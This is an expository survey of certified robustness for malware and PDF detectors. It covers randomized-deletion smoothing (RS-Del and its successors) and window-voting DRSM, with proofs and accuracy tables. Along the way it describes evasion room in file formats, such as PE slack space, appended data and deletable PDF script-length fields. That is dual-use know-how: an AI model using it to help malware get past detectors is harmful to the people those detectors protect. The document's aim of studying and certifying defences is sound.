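# Certified and verifiable robustness for malware and PDF detectors

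## What a robustness guarantee says about a malware detector

Malware detectors classify files as malicious or harmless. For a long time they relied mainly on signatures, hand-written rules that each match a small family of known malware. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, point out that such rules usually miss new malware, even when it works in the same way as the old. Models that learn from large collections of labelled files can generalise further, but someone who controls a malicious file can keep altering it until the model classifies it as harmless.

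A certified malware detector comes with a mathematical proof that no change of a stated kind and size can turn its verdict on a given file from malicious to benign. The proof covers every such change, including those no attacker has tried yet. How useful the proof is in practice depends on which changes it covers and how many files it works for.

Most of this work concerns static detection, in which a model classifies a file without running it. The alternative, dynamic analysis, runs the program in a specially equipped virtual machine and records what it does. Raff and colleagues expect dynamic analysis to matter in the long run, but they note that it takes a great deal of computing, that the virtual machine may differ from the machines the malware was written for, and that some malware checks for an analysis environment and behaves harmlessly when it finds one. A static detector avoids these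 problems, but it has to judge a file only by its contents, which the attacker writes.

### Two file formats and the room they leave

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file opens with a header left over from MS-DOS. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) explains that only two items in this header still matter to a modern program: the two-byte signature "MZ" and a four-byte number that gives the position of the real headers. An attacker can overwrite the header's other bytes and the program will still start. The real headers hold the information Windows needs to load the program into memory, and a section table lists the blocks of code and data that follow, called sections.

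The format also leaves free space inside and after the sections. Under Microsoft's documented rules, the size of each section on disk must be a multiple of the file alignment. With an alignment of 512 bytes, 1,300 bytes of code take up 1,536 bytes on disk, and the last 236 are padding, known as slack space. An attacker can also append data after the last section, where it doesn't affect how the program runs but is still read by a detector. The order of the contents is largely flexible too, because the headers use pointers to locate everything.

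The body of a PDF consists of numbered objects, many of them dictionaries of keys and values, which refer to one another by number. A PDF reader starts from the trailer at the end of the file, which identifies the root object, and follows the references from there. Keeping only the shortest path from the root to each object turns these references into a tree, with branches such as /Root/Pages and /Root/Metadata. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a malicious PDF whose root has an /OpenAction entry leading to an object that contains JavaScript, which runs as soon as the victim opens the document. The object also has a field for the script's length, but many PDF readers work without a correct length, so malware authors can delete the field to mislead a classifier and the script will still run in those readers.

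### Three kinds of model

MalConv, the detector by Raff and colleagues, works on the raw bytes of a Windows executable. It turns each byte into eight learned numbers, because a byte's numerical value has no fixed meaning, so 77 is no more like 78 than like 200. A layer of 128 filters then passes over the file in windows of 500 bytes. MalConv keeps only the strongest response of each filter, wherever in the file it occurred, and a final layer turns these 128 values into a malice score. Ignoring position suits a format whose parts can move around. It may also explain why MalConv is easy to evade, since, as Demetrio and colleagues note, inserted bytes can override the real program's responses wherever those bytes are placed.

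Implementations of MalConv usually accept up to 2 MB, cutting off longer files and padding shorter ones. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces how later researchers tried deeper convolutional networks and then Transformers on raw bytes. But MalConv has remained a common starting point for certified detectors, including those in *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) and *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

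Tree ensembles work from features, a fixed list of measurements that a program first extracts from the file, such as header fields, imported functions, suspicious strings and how often each byte value occurs. Many small decision trees then each contribute to a combined score. The widely used EMBER benchmark supplies both the feature list and the training data for such models. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes its newest edition, which has 2,568 features and covers more than 3.2 million files in six formats, including PDF. Using features complicates a guarantee because one edit to a file may change dozens of them or none. A proof about limited changes to the features must still be translated into edits that an attacker could make.

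For PDFs, the translation is easier with the right features. Hidost, an open-source PDF classifier, uses a fixed list of tree paths and records whether each is present (1) or absent (0). Its developers found about 9 million paths in their collection and kept the 6,087 that occurred in at least 1,000 files. Chen and colleagues, with a smaller collection, used 3,514. An older classifier, PDFrate, relies on 202 features that include many counts, such as the number of pages. An attacker can insert pages to raise such a count as high as the computer's integers go, so a proof has almost no limit to work with. With Hidost's features, anything the attacker inserts beneath /Root/Pages flips at most 1,195 features from 0 to 1 in Chen and colleagues' data, so the set of possible inputs is large but bounded.

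### Why surviving attacks is weak evidence

In an evasion attack, the attacker starts with a file that the detector flags and looks for a variant that the detector passes but that still does its harmful work. A careless change to an executable can stop it from running, so attackers can either edit freely and test each variant in an emulator, which is slow, or edit only where changes do no damage, such as in appended data. Malware also gets past detectors outside the laboratory. Joyce and colleagues assembled 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal detected at first.

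The obvious way to test a defence, running known attacks against it and counting the files that get through, has a poor record. Huang and colleagues recall that researchers had defeated the defences in six of nine papers accepted at one machine-learning conference in 2018, months before the conference took place. Researchers defeated thirteen more defences soon afterwards.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how such a test can mislead. They trained a PDF classifier on malicious files with whole subtrees inserted or deleted, a common defence known as adversarial training. Then they attacked it with a gradient-based search, which at each step changes the feature that most raises the benign score. When the search could insert anything within any one of the subtrees directly under the root, the classifier detected 84.6% of the malicious test files. When the same kind of search could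 insert under all 42 subtrees at once, detection rose to 94.7%. The higher figure is not a valid measure of robustness, because every insertion available to the first search was also available to the second, which failed to find some that evade the classifier.

Chen and colleagues also analysed the same classifier formally under the one-subtree limit, but the analysis could not guarantee a correct verdict on any of the files. The true share of files that no such insertion can disguise therefore lies between 0% and 84.6%. The attack results alone did not show that the range was this wide. Raising its lower end requires a proof, because attacks can only lower the upper end.

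### Certificates, radii and accuracy

Such a proof, for one file, is a certificate. Write f for the detector, x for the file and N(x) for a stated set of altered versions of x. A certificate is a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in N(x).

Huang and colleagues calculate that at least 255^r different files lie within r single-byte edits of any given file. For 128 edits, that is more than 10^308 files, too many to check one at a time, so a certificate has to rest on an argument about the whole set.

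The set usually consists of everything within some distance of the original. For bytes, a natural measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one file into another. For PDFs, Chen and colleagues use the subtree distance, the number of subtrees directly under the root in which two PDFs differ. The certified radius of a file is the largest distance for which a certificate holds. It depends on the method of proof as well as the detector, so a better proof can enlarge the radius without changing the model. The practical significance of a radius also depends on its unit. A subtree distance of one can mean a single deleted field or a thousand inserted pages, while 128 bytes is small compared with attacks that add tens of kilobytes.

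Clean accuracy is the share of test files that a detector classifies correctly when nobody has altered them to evade it. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of those files that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Chen and colleagues call certified accuracy "verified robust accuracy" and compute it over malicious PDFs only.

Suppose the detector classifies nine of ten test files correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. Of those nine files, one has a certified radius of 0 bytes, two have a radius of 40 bytes, four have a radius of 130 bytes and two have a radius of 500 bytes. The certified accuracy is as follows.

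| Radius r (bytes) | Files correct and certified at r | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 40 | 8 | 80% |
| 128 | 6 | 60% |
| 500 | 2 | 20% |

The tenth file is malware that the detector classifies as benign. It may well have a certified radius, say 200 bytes, but it adds nothing to any row. The certificate proves only that the detector will keep misclassifying the file as benign after any change within that radius.

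Certified accuracy can therefore never exceed clean accuracy, which makes it hard to compare directly with attack results. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of initially detected malware files that the attack turns into a benign verdict. This excludes files the detector missed from the start. If an attack on the ten files above fails every time, its success rate is 0%, even though certified accuracy could not have been higher than 90%. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the share of inputs that survived attack exceeded certified accuracy in every setting, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper notes that the two measures have different denominators, which accounts for part of the gap.

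Certified accuracy on malware means little without the false positive rate, the share of benign files that the detector labels malicious. A detector that labels every file malicious has 100% certified accuracy on malware at any radius, but it is useless. Huang and colleagues, for instance, set their detectors to a false positive rate of 0.5% before comparing them.

### How far a certificate reaches

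Some certificates are exact, while others hold only with high probability. Saha and colleagues' detector cuts a file into fixed windows, classifies each and counts the votes, and its exact certificate follows directly from the count. Huang and colleagues' detector relies on the proportion of votes over a vast number of possible altered copies of a file, so it has to estimate that proportion from a random sample. In their main experiments, they drew 4,000 copies per file and set the permitted error, α, to 0.05, so the certificate holds with probability 1 − α, or 95%. The remaining 5% is the risk of a misleading sample, not the share of attacks that will succeed. If the sample is representative, the guarantee covers every change within the radius. When the sample is too ambiguous to support a verdict, the detector abstains, and the file does not count towards certified accuracy.

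The set of changes that a certificate covers nearly always includes files that are useless to an attacker. Among all the files within 128 byte edits of a piece of malware, some will not run and some will run but do nothing harmful. In a PDF example from Chen and colleagues, an attacker inserts only one of the two entries that a script needs. The script cannot run, but the detector must still call the file malicious for their proof to hold. This requirement is stricter than necessary, but the certificate is still sound, because a proof that covers every file in the set also covers the working malware in it. Huang and colleagues doubt that the extra files can be excluded, because nobody has a good way to specify exactly which altered files behave like the original.

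This strictness makes a failure to certify a file ambiguous. An evasion may exist, the only variants that change the verdict may be broken files, or there may be no such variant and the mathematics was too loose to prove it. Many files can fall into this uncertain state. On Chen and colleagues' undefended baseline classifier, their analysis verified 49.82% of the malicious test files against deletions within any two subtrees, while their gradient attack left 88.44% correctly detected. Nearly two files in five therefore had neither a proof nor a successful attack.

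Each of these certificates covers only one file, so a new piece of malware needs its own. A certified accuracy of 60% on a test set only estimates how often new files will get one, and the estimate can become less accurate as malware changes. A global property is a different type of guarantee, proved for all possible inputs to a classifier. The best-known example in malware detection is monotonicity, which means that if file x′ has every feature at least as high as file x, its malice score is at least as high too. An attacker who only adds features to a detected file therefore can never lower its score, and this holds for future malware too. However, monotonicity alone does not guarantee that the detector catches the file in the first place.

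### The idea of smoothing

Many certificates for malware detectors rest on smoothing, which *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) describes as a prominent technique for certified robustness in machine learning. A smoothed detector makes many altered or partial copies of a file, classifies each with an ordinary model called the base classifier, and returns the verdict with the most votes. If an attacker edits a small part of the file, many of the copies will not contain that part, so their votes stay the same, and the edit can change only a limited number of the others. If "malicious" was ahead by more than those votes could overturn, the verdict stands, whatever the attacker wrote. This argument does not depend on how the base classifier works internally, so it applies to any model. However, the model must give sensible answers on damaged files, which in practice means training it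 on them, and it must be static, analyzing files without running them, because a program with missing pieces generally will not run. In randomized smoothing, the copies are random and the certificate holds with high probability, while derandomized smoothing uses a fixed set of partial copies and gives an exact certificate. The alterations need not resemble the attacker's edits. Huang and colleagues, for example, only delete bytes to make their copies, but their certificate also covers bytes that an attacker inserts or replaces.

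## Smoothing by deleting random bytes

RS-Del, short for randomized deletion, deletes bytes at random from copies of each file and uses MalConv as the base classifier. In the version Huang and colleagues consider the best compromise, each copy keeps only about one byte in 200, but the detector still classifies 96.5% of unaltered files correctly on one of their two datasets.

### From deleted bytes to a verdict

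The main setting is the deletion probability, p. To classify a file, RS-Del takes these steps:

1. Go through a copy of the file and delete each byte with probability p, deciding separately for each byte. The surviving bytes close up in their original order.
2. Run the base classifier on the surviving bytes and record its vote, malicious or benign.
3. Repeat this for 1,000 copies and choose the verdict with the most votes.
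4. Make 4,000 fresh copies, classify them as well, and count the votes for the chosen verdict.
5. From this count, calculate a lower confidence bound on the verdict's true share of the votes.
6. Convert the bound into a certified radius, or abstain if the bound is below one half.

The true share μ, which Huang and colleagues call the confidence, is the probability that the base classifier returns the chosen verdict on a randomly shortened copy. There are 2^n ways to delete bytes from a file of n bytes, so RS-Del can only estimate μ. Step 4 uses fresh copies because a verdict's lead tends to be too large in the votes that selected it.

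Huang and colleagues train the base classifier on shortened files of at least 500 bytes, the width of one MalConv window. They do not apply this minimum when they test the detector.

### Why the verdict survives r replaced bytes

Suppose the verdict on a file is "malicious" and an attacker replaces r of its bytes. The same randomly chosen positions are then deleted from both the original file and the attacked one. Each position is deleted independently with probability p, so all r replaced bytes are deleted with probability p^r. When that happens, the two shortened copies are identical, so the base classifier gives both the same vote.

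The copies can differ only under the other patterns, which have a total probability of 1 − p^r. At worst, every one of those patterns gave a malicious vote before the attack and gives a benign vote after it. The share of malicious votes on the attacked file, μ′, therefore satisfies

μ′ ≥ μ − (1 − p^r).

The verdict stays malicious as long as μ′ is at least one half. Solving for r gives

r ≤ log(3/2 − μ) / log p,

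and the certified radius is the largest whole number that satisfies this.

The argument holds even against an attacker who fully knows the model and the certification method and has unlimited computing power. However, it applies to the true share μ′, which could be barely above one half at the edge of the radius. In that case, a detector that estimates the share from a few thousand copies would usually abstain.

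With p = 0.995, even a confidence of μ = 1 gives log(0.5) / log(0.995) = 138.3, so no file can have a radius above 138 bytes. But μ cannot be proved to be exactly 1 from a sample. If all 4,000 votes agree, the 95% lower bound is 0.05^(1/4000), or about 0.99925, because any smaller share would produce a unanimous result less than 5% of the time. The formula then gives 137.98, which rounds down to 137 bytes.

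With up to six dissenting votes out of 4,000, the radius is still 137 bytes. Drawing more copies could add only one byte to it. To certify much larger changes under this formula, the detector has to delete more of the file.

### Attackers who only insert or only delete

An attacker who only inserts bytes leaves every original byte in the file. With probability p^r, a random deletion pattern removes all r inserted bytes. What remains is then an ordinary random copy of the original file, which gets a malicious vote with probability μ. This gives μ′ ≥ p^r μ, so the verdict holds for

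r ≤ log(1/(2μ)) / log p.

For an attacker who only deletes bytes, start from the original file instead. With probability p^r, a random copy of it lacks all r bytes that the attacker removes, and such a copy follows the same distribution as a random copy of the attacked file. The remaining copies can contribute at most 1 − p^r to μ. So μ ≤ p^r μ′ + 1 − p^r, which rearranges to μ′ ≥ 1 − (1 − μ)/p^r, and the verdict holds for

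r ≤ log(2(1 − μ)) / log p.

Setting p = 0.995 in the three formulas gives the following radii, in bytes. The formula for replaced bytes also covers any mixture of edits, as explained below.

| Confidence μ | Any edits | Insertions only | Deletions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 21 | 36 | 44 |
| 0.75 | 57 | 80 | 138 |
| 0.90 | 101 | 117 | 321 |
| 0.99 | 134 | 136 | 780 |
| 0.99925 (4,000 unanimous votes) | 137 | 138 | 1,297 |

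Attackers who can only delete bytes are the weakest, especially when confidence is high. The base classifier has already voted on thousands of copies with nearly all their bytes missing, so deleting a few hundred more from the original file changes those copies very little.

The paper's labels for these two cases are easy to misread. In their summary of radii by type of edit, Huang and colleagues count the edits that would turn the attacked file back into the original, so a byte that the attacker inserts counts as a deletion. The formula for an attacker who inserts bytes is therefore listed under deletions, and the formula for one who deletes bytes is listed under insertions.

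The appendix on the malware attacker counts edits in the opposite direction, from the original file to the attacked one, so a reader who combines the two will pick the wrong formula. At a confidence of 0.90, that reader would conclude that the detector withstands 321 inserted bytes, when the proof supports only 117. The mismatch does not affect the main results, because the Levenshtein distance between two files is the same in both directions.

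### Mixed edits and the longest common subsequence

Real attacks can combine all three kinds of edit. Inserting a byte near the start of a file shifts everything after it, so positions in the original and edited files no longer match. Huang and colleagues handle this by aligning the two files along a longest common subsequence, which is the longest string that deletions alone can produce from both. For the strings ABCD and AXCDE, it is ACD.

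Every deletion pattern that keeps only bytes from this common string has a partner on the other file that leaves the same bytes. For example, reducing ABCD to AD means deleting B and C and keeping two letters, which has probability p²(1 − p)². Reducing AXCDE to AD means deleting X, C and E and keeping two letters, which has probability p³(1 − p)², or p times the first probability. The ratio is the same for every such pair because both patterns keep the same number of letters and the second file is one letter longer.

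In general, if the original has n bytes and the attacked file has n′, the ratio is p^(n′ − n). A pattern's vote on one file therefore also counts for its paired pattern on the other, with a known weight.

The other patterns keep at least one byte from outside the common string, and nothing ties their votes together. Huang and colleagues assume the worst about them: on the original file they all voted for the verdict, and on the attacked file none of them do. If u bytes of the original lie outside the common string, the unpaired patterns on the original have a total probability of 1 − p^u. The bound becomes

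μ′ ≥ p^(n′ − n) (μ − 1 + p^u).

Now let the attacker replace s bytes, insert i and delete d. The file's length changes by i − d, and s + d of its original bytes fall outside the common string, so

μ′ ≥ p^(i − d) (μ − 1 + p^(s + d)).

Setting any two of the three counts to zero recovers the corresponding earlier bound. The last step is to find the most damaging mixture of r edits. Swapping a replacement for a deletion divides the bound by p, which raises it. Swapping a replacement for an insertion also raises the bound, because it brings the negative part, p^(i − d)(μ − 1), closer to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The worst case is therefore r replacements, so the radius for replacements also holds for Levenshtein distance.

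Most certificates based on randomized smoothing instead use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result that describes the best possible test for telling two probability distributions apart. In smoothing, the lemma identifies the base classifier that would lose the most votes in an attack while still having confidence μ on the original file. Finding that classifier requires ranking all possible copies by how much more likely they are to come from the original file than from the attacked one.

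With deletion, those likelihoods are very hard to calculate. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, explains that many different deletion patterns can leave the same string. Deleting either A from AAB leaves AB, for instance, and a string of a thousand bytes could come from a large file in an enormous number of ways. The calculation would also have to cover every attacked file within the radius, and these differ in length as well as content.

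The argument from common subsequences avoids the ranking, but its bound may be looser than necessary.

### Accuracy and radii on Windows malware

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on two collections of Windows programs, each about half malicious. One of them, Sleipnir2, has 13,904 test files. Its malware comes from the public repository VirusShare, and its benign files come from a single Windows 7 virtual machine where the researchers had installed more than 300 software packages.

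VTFeed has 27,832 test files, which an earlier team sampled from VirusTotal's live feed over two weeks in 2020. The team labelled a file malicious if at least 40 of 68 antivirus products flagged it and benign if none did, and discarded the rest. The researchers tried only two deletion rates on VTFeed because its terms of use didn't allow them to put it on their computing cluster.

| Dataset | Deletion probability p | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Highest possible radius (bytes) | Median radius as share of file size |
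|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | no smoothing | 98.9% | – | – | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 0.90 | 97.1% | 6 | 6 | 0.0023% |
| Sleipnir2 | 0.95 | 97.8% | 13 | 13 | 0.0052% |
| Sleipnir2 | 0.97 | 97.4% | 22 | 22 | 0.0093% |
| Sleipnir2 | 0.99 | 98.1% | 68 | 68 | 0.0262% |
| Sleipnir2 | 0.995 | 96.5% | 137 | 138 | 0.0555% |
| Sleipnir2 | 0.999 | 83.7% | 688 | 692 | 0.2269% |
| VTFeed | no smoothing | 98.9% | – | – | – |
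| VTFeed | 0.97 | 92.1% | 22 | 22 | 0.0045% |
| VTFeed | 0.99 | 86.9% | 68 | 68 | 0.0122% |

The median radii are at or very close to the highest values the formula allows, so almost all copies of a typical file receive the same label. On Sleipnir2, deleting 99.5% of the bytes lowers accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while deleting 99.9% lowers it by more than 15 points and makes the detector abstain on 3.4% of files.

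At p = 0.995, certified accuracy at 128 bytes is 91%. A file needs a confidence of about 97.4% to reach that radius, so even a large majority for the correct verdict can be too small. To show what 128 bytes can mean, Huang and colleagues ran a set of hand-written signatures for the scanning tool YARA on a sample of VTFeed programs. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the signature.

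RS-Del loses more accuracy on VTFeed than on Sleipnir2. Huang and colleagues put the VTFeed loss at 7% at most, which fits their result at p = 0.97, but their figures show a loss of 12 points at p = 0.99. On Sleipnir2, the loss at p = 0.99 is less than one point. Nobody has reported how RS-Del performs on VTFeed at p = 0.995, so the combination of 96.5% accuracy and a 137-byte radius has been shown only on Sleipnir2, whose benign files all came from one machine.

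Overall accuracy also doesn't separate missed malware from false positives. Huang and colleagues hold false positives at 0.5%, so almost all of the lost accuracy is missed malware. On Sleipnir2, the unsmoothed MalConv misses 1.8% of malicious files, while RS-Del at p = 0.995 misses 6.8%, nearly four times as many. On VTFeed at p = 0.99, an overall accuracy of 86.9% implies that the detector catches only about three quarters of the malware. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers used the test files to set the false positive rate.

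### Why accuracy survives heavy deletion

Huang and colleagues offer two possible explanations for how a detector can work with so little of each file. One is that the copies together contain much more of the file than any single copy does. At p = 0.995, the chance that a given byte is missing from all 1,000 copies is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, so the vote uses more than 99% of the file.

They make the same claim for p = 0.999, that the copies cover almost all of the file in expectation, but the same calculation gives only about 63%. Coverage also cannot be the whole explanation, because the base classifier never combines the copies. Each vote depends on one small sample of bytes, so the majority can be right only if most of those samples contain enough evidence.

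The other explanation is that malware in these datasets may be easy to recognise from signals that survive deletion. The length of a shortened copy still indicates the size of the original file, and the proportions of byte values stay roughly the same. Many patterns that help identify malware also occur more than once in a file, so deleting one instance may leave another intact.

This explanation fits the difference between the two datasets, since the strength of such signals would depend on where the files came from. It also suggests a weakness, because an attacker can shift overall size and byte proportions by adding enough content, as some of the attacks on RS-Del did.

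A simpler explanation for the sharp fall at p = 0.999 may be that the base classifier is voting on inputs shorter than any it was trained on. If a radius of 137 bytes is 0.0555% of a file, the file is roughly 250,000 bytes long. At p = 0.995, such a file keeps about 1,250 bytes, enough to fill two MalConv windows. At p = 0.999, it keeps about 250, which is half a window and less than the 500-byte minimum that the researchers enforced in training.

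### Deleting whole instructions

Byte-level deletion often deletes only part of a machine instruction. The instruction "sub esp, 5Ch", for example, is three bytes long, and a copy may keep any one or two of them. Huang and colleagues therefore tried a version that keeps or deletes each instruction as a unit. They used Ghidra, a disassembler, to find where each instruction begins and ends. The proof is unchanged, except that the radius counts instructions and other units instead of bytes.

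The results on Sleipnir2 are similar. At p = 0.995, clean accuracy is 96.8% and the median radius is 137 units. At p = 0.999, accuracy falls to 86.1% and the median radius rises to 689 units. An instruction may contain several bytes, so 137 units can cover more of a program than 137 bytes.

The unit-level radius depends on how the disassembler divides the file, though. Instructions for common Windows processors vary in length, so changing one byte can alter where the disassembler places later boundaries. A small edit to the bytes could then count as a change to many units, and the certificate would cover fewer such edits than its radius suggests.

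### A lower bar for calling a file malicious

Few attackers gain anything from making a benign file look malicious, yet a simple majority vote gives both verdicts the same protection. RS-Del can favour one of them through a threshold η, the share of malicious votes at which the detector calls a file malicious. With η = 5%, an attacker has to turn more than 95% of the votes benign before the verdict changes. The certified radius of a malicious verdict becomes

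log(1 + η − μ) / log p,

rounded down. For a benign verdict, 1 − η takes the place of η.

With such a low threshold, far more benign files would also be classified as malicious. To keep the false positive rate at 0.5%, Huang and colleagues make the base classifier stricter about labeling each copy malicious. These are their results on Sleipnir2 with p = 0.995.

| Threshold η | Missed malware | Median radius, malicious verdicts (highest possible) | Median radius, benign verdicts |
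|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 137 (138) | 137 |
| 10% | 6.8% | 455 (459) | 20 |
| 5% | 6.6% | 578 (597) | 10 |
| 1% | 7.1% | 582 (918) | 1 |
| 0.5% | 6.9% | 506 (1,057) | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 5% roughly quadruples the median radius for malware without increasing missed malware or false positives. The radius for benign files shrinks from 137 bytes to 10, which matters only if someone wants to get harmless software blocked.

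Lowering η below 5% brings almost no further gain. The highest possible radius keeps rising, but fewer files come near it. The median radii imply that confidence on a typical malicious file falls from about 99.5% at η = 5% to 95.6% at η = 1% and 92.6% at η = 0.5%, probably because the stricter base classifier labels fewer copies of real malware as malicious.

This adjustment enlarges the radius without deleting more bytes, which makes it one of the paper's most useful results for malware detection. But Huang and colleagues report it only for Sleipnir2.

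### Deleting bytes compared with masking them

Before RS-Del, Levine and Feizi developed randomized ablation, a related method for images. It masks a random selection of an input's elements with a special blank value and leaves the input's length unchanged. Huang and colleagues adapted it to MalConv for comparison and called it RS-Abn. Its certificate covers only replaced bytes, so it does not hold if even one byte is inserted.

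RS-Abn keeps a fixed number of bytes, k, in every copy of a file of n bytes. Its bound on the confidence after r replacements is

μ − 1 + C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bytes out of n. The fraction is the probability that none of the kept bytes is one of the r replaced bytes, so it does the same job as p^r in RS-Del's bound. Huang and colleagues prove that p^r is always at least as large. With equal confidence and equal shares of hidden bytes, RS-Del's certificate is therefore at least as strong, even for the only kind of edit that RS-Abn covers.

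In their tests on Sleipnir2, RS-Del also had higher certified accuracy at every radius when both methods hid the same share of the file. The difference between the two bounds cannot explain much of this advantage. For a file of 250,000 bytes with 138 replaced bytes and p = 0.995, the two probabilities differ by only about 0.0001.

Training probably matters more. The blank values dominated learning in RS-Abn, and even after the researchers corrected for this, the base classifier learned more slowly and made larger errors. MalConv's 500-byte window may add to the problem, since it contains only two or three real bytes when 99.5% are blank. Deletion puts the surviving bytes next to each other, so they fill the window.

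The comparison also gives some indication of how tight RS-Del's bound is. With RS-Abn's way of making copies, no proof can give a better certificate for replaced bytes unless it uses more information about the model. Huang and colleagues take RS-Del's stronger results as a sign that its own bound is close to the best possible, at least for replacements. This evidence is indirect, because the optimality of RS-Abn's bound does not establish how tight RS-Del's is.

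### Later versions for text

Two later papers extend randomized deletion, but neither tests it on malware. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applies it to text classification and deletes words instead of bytes. It also changes the certificate for problems with more than two classes. RS-Del's formula for that case requires the leading class to keep at least half of the votes after an attack. CERT-ED compares the leading class with the runner-up, so it can certify a prediction even when the leading class has no majority.

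If μ₁ is a lower bound on the leading class's share and μ₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's, the radius is

log((2 + μ₂ − μ₁)/2) / log p,

rounded down. With two classes, μ₂ is 1 − μ₁ and the formula reduces to RS-Del's. A detector that sorts malware into families would need a certificate of this kind.

Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED on five collections of news articles, film reviews and emails. On a spam dataset with p = 0.90, it classified 97.8% of messages correctly, compared with 98.0% for the same language model without smoothing, and the median radius was six words. CERT-ED was more accurate than RanMASK, a method that masks words, on four of the five datasets. The exception was a collection of short news items averaging 38 words, where masking may have helped RanMASK because it preserves the length of the text. The results on longer texts agree with those for executables, which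 are longer still.

AdaptDel varies the deletion rate with the length of the input. With a fixed p of 0.995, a 10,000-byte program keeps about 50 bytes and a 2,000,000-byte program keeps about 10,000, although the larger one could probably lose more without harm. AdaptDel sets the rate for an input of length n to 1 − k/n, subject to a minimum, so longer inputs all keep about k elements.

This complicates the proof, because an attacker who changes the length of an input also changes its deletion rate. The probability ratio between paired deletion patterns is then no longer fixed but depends on how many elements they keep. Huang and colleagues treat the search for the worst base classifier as a knapsack problem. Each item is a deletion pattern with two probabilities, one on the original input and one on the attacked input. The worst classifier votes for the verdict on a set of patterns whose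 total probability is enough to match the observed confidence on the original input and as small as possible on the attacked input.

The solution is to take patterns in order of the ratio between the two probabilities until the first total is high enough. The certification procedure repeats this at each radius for every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements, and stops when the verdict could change. With a constant deletion rate, the result matches RS-Del's bound except for a term typically below 10^−7. AdaptDel also counts edits from the original input to the attacked one, which makes clear which edits are insertions and which are deletions.

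On four text datasets, AdaptDel and a variant that tunes the deletion rate separately for different length ranges increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average over earlier methods, and reduced clean accuracy by at most two points. The gains were largest for long inputs. Executables vary in length far more than these texts, so they are a natural next test. A typical Sleipnir2 file can be classified from about 1,250 surviving bytes. If the same were true of a 2,000,000-byte program, its deletion rate would be roughly 0.9994, and a fixed rate that high allows a certified radius of up to about 1,100 bytes.

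## Voting over separate windows of the file

RS-Del's certificates allow edits anywhere in a file, but in the published tests they cover only a few hundred bytes of edits. Many attacks on Windows malware write one large block, for example after the last section. Derandomized smoothing over separate windows of the file suits that pattern because a block no longer than a window can change at most two votes, even if it is hundreds of kilobytes long.

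Levine and Feizi introduced this method in 2020 to defend image classifiers against an attacker who pastes a patch over part of a picture. Two groups adapted it to malware at about the same time. Saha and colleagues built DRSM (De-Randomized Smoothed MalConv), and *Certified robustness of static deep learning-based malware detectors* (Gibert, Zizzo and Le, 2023) proposed a detector that votes over much smaller pieces.

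### How DRSM counts votes

DRSM keeps MalConv's 2 MB limit and pads shorter files with zeros. It then cuts the input into n windows of equal size w. MalConv, the base classifier, labels each window malicious or benign. In training, every window carries the label of the whole file. A tied vote counts as malicious. The version with eight windows is called DRSM-8, and the other versions are also named for their number of windows.

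Suppose an attacker rewrites p consecutive bytes. If the block starts exactly at a window boundary, it occupies ⌈p/w⌉ windows, where the brackets mean rounding up. If it starts anywhere else, it may spill over into one more. The attacker can therefore touch at most

Δ = ⌈p/w⌉ + 1

windows. All the others contain the same bytes as before, so their votes stay the same.

In the worst case, all Δ windows voted malicious before the attack and vote benign after it. Each of these changes takes one vote from the malicious side and adds one to the benign side, so the margin shrinks by 2Δ. With n_m malicious and n_b benign votes on the original file, a malicious verdict is certain to survive if

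n_m ≥ n_b + 2Δ.

A benign verdict needs a larger margin, n_b > n_m + 2Δ, because ties count as malicious. The two counts add up to n, so for an even number of windows a malicious verdict needs at least n/2 + Δ votes and a benign one needs at least n/2 + Δ + 1.

DRSM classifies all n windows, so this certificate is exact, but it applies only when the altered bytes are contiguous. An attacker who changes one byte in each window could in principle change every vote. The 137 bytes covered by RS-Del's certificate can be anywhere in the file.

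### Eight windows and four

With n = 8, each window is 256 KB long. A block of up to 256 KB can touch two windows, so Δ = 2 and a malicious verdict needs six of the eight votes to be certified. If the attacker flips two of those six, the result is a 4–4 tie, which still counts as malicious. A benign verdict needs seven votes, because a tie would change it to malicious.

With n = 4, the windows are 512 KB long and a block can still touch two of them. Certifying a malicious verdict now requires all four votes, and certifying a benign one would require five, which is impossible with four windows. DRSM-4 can therefore never certify a benign file, and its certified accuracy of 12.2% comes entirely from malware. About half the test files are malicious, so DRSM-4 certifies roughly a quarter of the malware.

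The table gives the results on the test set. The first certified column covers any block up to the size of one window, which varies by model. The second uses a 200 KB block for every model and comes from the results in the paper's appendix.

| Windows n | Window size | Malicious votes needed at Δ = 2 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, block of one window | Certified accuracy, block of 200 KB |
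|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KB | 4 of 4 | 98.18% | 12.20% | 12.20% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 6 of 8 | 97.79% | 40.85% | 40.85% |
| 12 | 171 KB | 8 of 12 | 95.88% | 46.21% | 32.90% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 10 of 16 | 93.30% | 49.17% | 31.79% |
| 20 | 102 KB | 12 of 20 | 91.15% | 52.68% | 47.13% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 14 of 24 | 90.24% | 53.97% | 45.10% |

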